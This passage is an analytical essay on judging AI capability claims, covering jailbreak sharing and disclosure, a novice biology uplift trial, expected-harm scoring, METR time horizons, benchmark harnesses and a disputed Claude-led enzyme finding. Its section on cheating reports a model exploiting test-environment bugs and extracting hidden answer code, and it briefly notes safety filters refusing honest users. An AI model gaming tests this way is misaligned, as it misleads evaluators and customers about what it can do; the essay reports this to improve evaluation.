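or about one in 22,000. Someone will almost certainly find a way through, and if that person posts it online, the other 9,999 can use it too. The average person's chance of success then rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, although the model and its safeguards are exactly as they were.

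An evaluator could give the product a score of 0.001, based on its average elicitor, or almost 1, based on its best. The average is the right score if she wants to know how many people will succeed and they keep their findings to themselves. If people share their findings, she needs to know what the best of them can find, how fast it spreads and how soon the developer can fix it.

The choice can change which of two products looks safer. Suppose each of the 10,000 people has a 1% chance of getting through in a second product, but every successful technique works only on the account of the person who found it. About 100 people will get through, whether or not they share techniques. The first product is therefore safer if nobody shares (10 successes against 100), but the second is safer if people share freely (100 against 10,000).

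Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because not everyone who finds a jailbreak passes it on. If each finder has a 1% chance of sharing, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 people both finds a way through and shares it is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If each finder has a 10% chance of sharing a jailbreak, the chance that someone shares one is about 63%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by persuading finders to report jailbreaks privately, even if jailbreaks remain as easy to find as before.

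The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If so, better reporting channels might reduce misuse more cheaply than some improvements to the safeguards.

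The published figures partly reflect which attacks people have already shared, so they can fall suddenly when someone shares a new one. Davies's team needed only ten minutes for the earlier of its two models because it used a public attack it already knew. FAR.AI found that a person could locate the building blocks of some working jailbreaks on public forums and in code repositories in about 15 minutes.

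It also weakens the safety case's claim that a month is soon enough to respond. The simulation assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start, but a widely publicised one might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. In the invented example, if the safeguards failed completely and attempts rose from 20 to 60 a year, expected harm would reach $2.4 billion instead of $800 million. The risk could then pass the limit well before three months.

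FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest safeguards available. An attacker who can get what he needs from Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend $14,000 on Claude Fable 5. But this holds only if the poorly guarded model is good enough at the task, and the leaderboard ranks safeguards without measuring how much each model could help an attacker.

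### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Someone who gets past a model's safeguards still has to use its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a trial with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial didn't test whether safeguards work.

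Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

Other results were slightly more favourable to the models. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people a little or more than doubled their chances.

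The trial was too small to show that the models gave no real help. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results apply to beginners who work alone for about 150 hours, with equipment and materials provided, using unguarded models from mid-2025. In the uplift model's terms, they compare success with and without an unguarded assistant at one attempt length. They provide little evidence about experts, teams or the models of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate.

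The participants may also have been poor at drawing out what the models could do. They had four hours of training in using language models, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In one task, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may miss such errors and not know what to ask next. The same models had scored well on biology tests with questions written by experts, so those scores were a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models.

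### Severity and the chance of carrying it out

Many safety tests ignore this last step and count every harmful answer as equally bad. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose weighting each answer like this:

expected harm = severity × Pr(the user carries it out, given the model's response).

The probability falls as the money, skill, equipment, time and legal risk involved increase. A language model rated each request from 1 to 5 for severity and for how hard it would be to carry out, and people checked the difficulty ratings.

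The tested models refused requests more reliably when the tasks were hard to carry out. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average difficulty ratings of only 1.35 and 1.13, while the average ratings in four standard test sets were about one and a half times as high. A developer who reports its model's refusal rate on such tests may therefore overstate how reliably the model refuses the harmful requests people usually make.

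Multiplying severity by likelihood makes sense, but five-point ratings are too crude for it. Suppose we also rate the likelihood that someone carries out the harm from 1 to 5. A catastrophe with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, while a lesser crime with severity 2 and likelihood 4 scores 8. If the catastrophe would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected number of deaths is 100. If the crime would kill one person and has an even chance of happening, the expected number is 0.5, so the ratings rank the two in the wrong order. The likelihood also depends on who receives the answer.

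*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates risk in yearly probabilities and deaths, and specifies who might misuse the AI. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Another version of the report has the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 deaths, which gives some idea of how rough such estimates are.

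GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also starts from the share of a specific group that AI would enable. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year.

Trials like Hong and colleagues' could supply these shares, but they would have to be much larger. On the core tasks, the models may have multiplied the success rate by anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 (95% interval). The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and 2.62 times that is about 17%, so the trial can't rule out a rise as large as ten percentage points among its own participants.

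## Crediting a model with a useful ability

The beginners' poor results in the Boston trial should only partly reassure an evaluator worried about misuse, because more skilled people might get more out of the same models. But a company that wants to sell a model to beginners as a laboratory assistant should take those results at face value.

An evaluator usually needs a higher cut-off on the reachability score to credit a model with a useful ability than to warn of a dangerous one. One success in a thousand attempts may be enough for an attacker who can recognise it and tolerate the failures. But most users need to get the result with ordinary prompts, at a cost they can accept, and to be able to tell whether it is right.

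### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model does X correctly with probability 0.5 on each attempt, independently of the others. How useful it is depends on what the user needs:

| What the user needs | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts, with a reliable way to recognise it | 1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999 |
| A right answer from one attempt, with no way to check it | 0.5 |
| Ten right answers in a row | 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001 |

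The first figure is pass@10, and it suits a mathematician who wants one proof and has a program that checks proofs. The last figure suits a bookkeeper who gives the model ten invoices a day and files the results without checking them. The mathematician can reasonably say that the model can do her task, but the bookkeeper can't say the same about his. He needs a model that gets each invoice right about 93.3% of the time for an even chance of a day without errors, and about 99.5% of the time for a 95% chance.

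Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 91% of the answers that pass are right. If the model is right one time in a hundred, only about 9% are. A rare success is therefore much less useful to someone with a good but imperfect checker than to someone with a perfect one.

Checking also takes time, which gives us a way to calculate a degree cut-off. Let c be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and h the cost of doing the work without the model. A user needs 1/p attempts on average to get a success, so the model saves effort if

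(c + v) / p < h, or p > (c + v) / h.

The cut-off is the same for someone who tries the model once and does the work herself if it fails. Suppose a task would take a programmer 60 minutes, and writing the prompt takes two minutes. If she can check the result in ten minutes, the model is worth using if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than 78% of the time.

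Cost can also change which model deserves more credit. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks at an average of $51 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second, with 10.9% at $16. Each success therefore cost about $430 with Opus and $150 with Carbon, excluding the cost of checking the work. No model completed any of the legal tasks, so Opus's 12% success rate doesn't apply to legal work.

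SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For an honest user, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer, so it should count against the product, even if not against the model.

### One proof at a time

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, is the nearest thing to a perfect checker. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures, which are associated with Paul Erdős and were all open in August 2026. The model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

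Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. The computation cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, so the average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3%, for two conjectures, because the other attempts didn't follow the fixed rules. That seems right. The claim "Astra can solve five of these" is true if the user has $220,000 and several tries at most problems, but the other four models weren't tested under those conditions.

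*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a mishap that shows how much the budget matters. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to about $550. During that run, Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405, so it didn't count towards the official score, which would have been three with a limit of $500.

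The repeated attempts also show that Astra's chance of success varied widely between conjectures, and that more attempts help only with problems within the model's reach. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. On the 61 conjectures with more than one completed attempt, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had that chance, Astra would have solved about 13 conjectures instead of five.

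Even a test that requires a proof in Lean has drawbacks. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test because it lacks the resources to write the argument out in Lean. A mathematician also still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, which Lean can't do, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about ten results that OpenAI announced in August.

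By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps solutions from its official runs separate from its own extra attempts and from outside work, such as OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This separation is useful because announcements rarely include failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. These details matter a good deal to a mathematician deciding whether to spend her grant on having a model work on her own problem, though not to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

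### Work that has to be right every time

Daily work is more like the bookkeeper's invoices, and the best-known measure of it has two versions with different degree cut-offs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon uses an 80% chance instead. GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

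METR gets both figures from one curve, which it fits to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at any success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8. The bookkeeper needs a 93.3% success rate for an even chance of a perfect day, and by the formula, GPT-5 reaches that rate on tasks of about five minutes. This is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

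A 50% horizon is also an average, and the model's chance of success can vary from task to task. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average is 50%, as in the example with the checker. But ten checked attempts at a randomly chosen task give about a 67% chance of at least one success, not 99.9%, because the model always fails at a third of the tasks. If someone gives it the same task ten times, the chance of ten right answers is about 33%, not 0.1%. The bookkeeper's chance is still 0.1%, because his ten tasks are all different.

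The 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions. METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after replacing all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Anyone using the 50% horizon alone would therefore have credited the model with less ability after its results improved.

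These tasks mostly come from software engineering, and a program can mark them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter 80% horizons than the benchmarks suggest. METR has begun to test less tidy work in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has an easy way to check the answers to such tasks, so a user can't make up for a low success rate by trying again.

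### When the model cheats

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depends enormously on how METR treats such runs:

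| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

When the aim is to credit a model with a useful ability, runs that pass only because the model found the tests should count as failures, since a customer who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes this way. Counting them as failures is risky when the aim is to rule out danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without it. Finding hidden code is also a skill that an attacker would value, though it's a different ability from the one the task tests.

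Discarding the runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's protocol, under which an output counts only if the model was attempting X. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which partly explains the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the variation may be due to the testers.

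### Help from the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. If a model must score 80% to count as able to play these games, Astra qualifies with the second harness but not with the first.

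In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's higher score, in the Provider Adapter, cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for its score in the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

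OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra's release. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level.

It seems fair to credit Astra itself with the 99.9%. The adapter contains no maps, rules or hints, and the reasoning it preserves is Astra's own. Similarly, a student who is allowed to keep her rough work during an exam still solves the problems herself. If engineers had written a maze-solving program into the harness, they would have supplied part of the solution. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could run code, and Astra wrote a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no such tools.

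The Standard score is still the better one for comparing companies, because every company's model gets the same help. Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. Astra led by 55 points in the Standard harness, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the 92 points implied by that comparison. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with the conditions labelled.

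### Help from the person asking

People can contribute more than software does. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from Epoch AI's collection of open mathematics problems. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI congratulated them and said they could be co-authors of any resulting paper. Epoch AI then ran the problem in its own test software, where three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved it at least some of the time. Barreto and Price deserve credit for finding out what the model could do, but the later runs are good evidence that this ability didn't depend on their particular skill.

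Sometimes the useful contribution is choosing the question. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models later proved one of Astra's ten results in ordinary chat windows, once people knew to ask. But someone who asks for a proof of a known result tells the model that a proof exists, which a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model doesn't get this help and has to work out for itself whether to prove or disprove each conjecture. Astra disproved two of them within the budget or close to it, including one that Erdős and his colleagues had suspected was true.

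Often there is no sensible way to divide credit for an ability between a model and the person prompting it. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts with a plain request and 90% with a specialist's prompt, and the specialist can't solve it alone. The success rate falls by 80 points without the prompt and by 90 without the model. If each got credit for what would be lost without it, the credit would add up to 170 points for a success rate of 90%. It's better for an evaluator to report both rates, so that readers without a specialist know to expect 10%.

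### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its biology laboratory had made a discovery led by Claude. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 examples, which Anthropic says it narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The pattern resembled the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

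A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished research described the same viral signatures, and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denies.

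Whether Mestre found the pattern first is a separate question from whether Claude can find such patterns. If the agents found it without help from his work, they showed the ability, though he may deserve the credit for the discovery. Similarly, a pupil who proves Pythagoras' theorem unaided shows real mathematical ability, even though it was first proved more than two thousand years ago. If Mestre's findings had reached the model, the result would be closer to the copied 57, and would be poor evidence that Claude could do the same with an enzyme nobody had studied.

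The public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. Anthropic could make its denial easier to believe by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's conversations. Success would rule out training on those conversations as the source, but not a hint from a staff member. Repeating the search on other enzymes would also show how often it finds anything interesting, which a single success can't show.

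Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". In a widely shared post, one of them argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic hasn't yet established what these sequences do. In its defence, the company says that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, and the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release. Both sides could accept that 950 agents, given a large database and a general request, took less than a day to flag a pattern that specialists think is worth investigating. Flagging such a pattern is a useful ability, but nobody has shown here that the agents can also discover a gene-editing mechanism.

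### A double standard?

A reader who compares a developer's safety report with its advertising may suspect a double standard, because a 5% success rate is enough to say that a model can help attackers but not enough to say that it can help programmers. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated will see this as bias towards alarm.

The error-cost rule partly answers the objection, since missing a useful capability usually does far less harm than missing a dangerous one. But the rule sets only the confidence cut-off, so it doesn't justify a lower degree cut-off for dangerous capabilities.

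The degree cut-off should depend on what the person can do with an unreliable model. The cut-off for danger is usually lower because attackers can often retry and throw away their failures, while customers often can't. But sometimes it should be higher. A burglar who gets one try at an alarm needs a model that is nearly always right, while a mathematician with a proof checker can benefit from one success in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who automatically set a lower cut-off for the burglar than for the mathematician would be biased.

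Different stakes also can't justify reporting the same evidence as two different facts about the model. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5 of 100 attempts. A company testing its own servers and a criminal can both test each exploit, and at that rate each has about a 95% chance of getting at least one that works in 60 independent attempts. The developer misleads one audience if it tells security firms that the model can write exploits, because they can retry, and tells a regulator that it can't, because it fails 95% of the time. Both statements could be true if criminals had worse access or a smaller budget, but the developer would have to say so and show that the difference is real.

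The developer should instead give everyone the same result, 5 out of 100, along with the prompts, harness and budget, and explain which decisions it supports. The same applies to the choice of what to count. A company could use the same runs to advertise GPT-5.6 Sol with a horizon of 270 hours and to reassure a regulator with one of 11.3 hours. METR made that harder by publishing all three estimates together and saying how it had treated the cheating in each.
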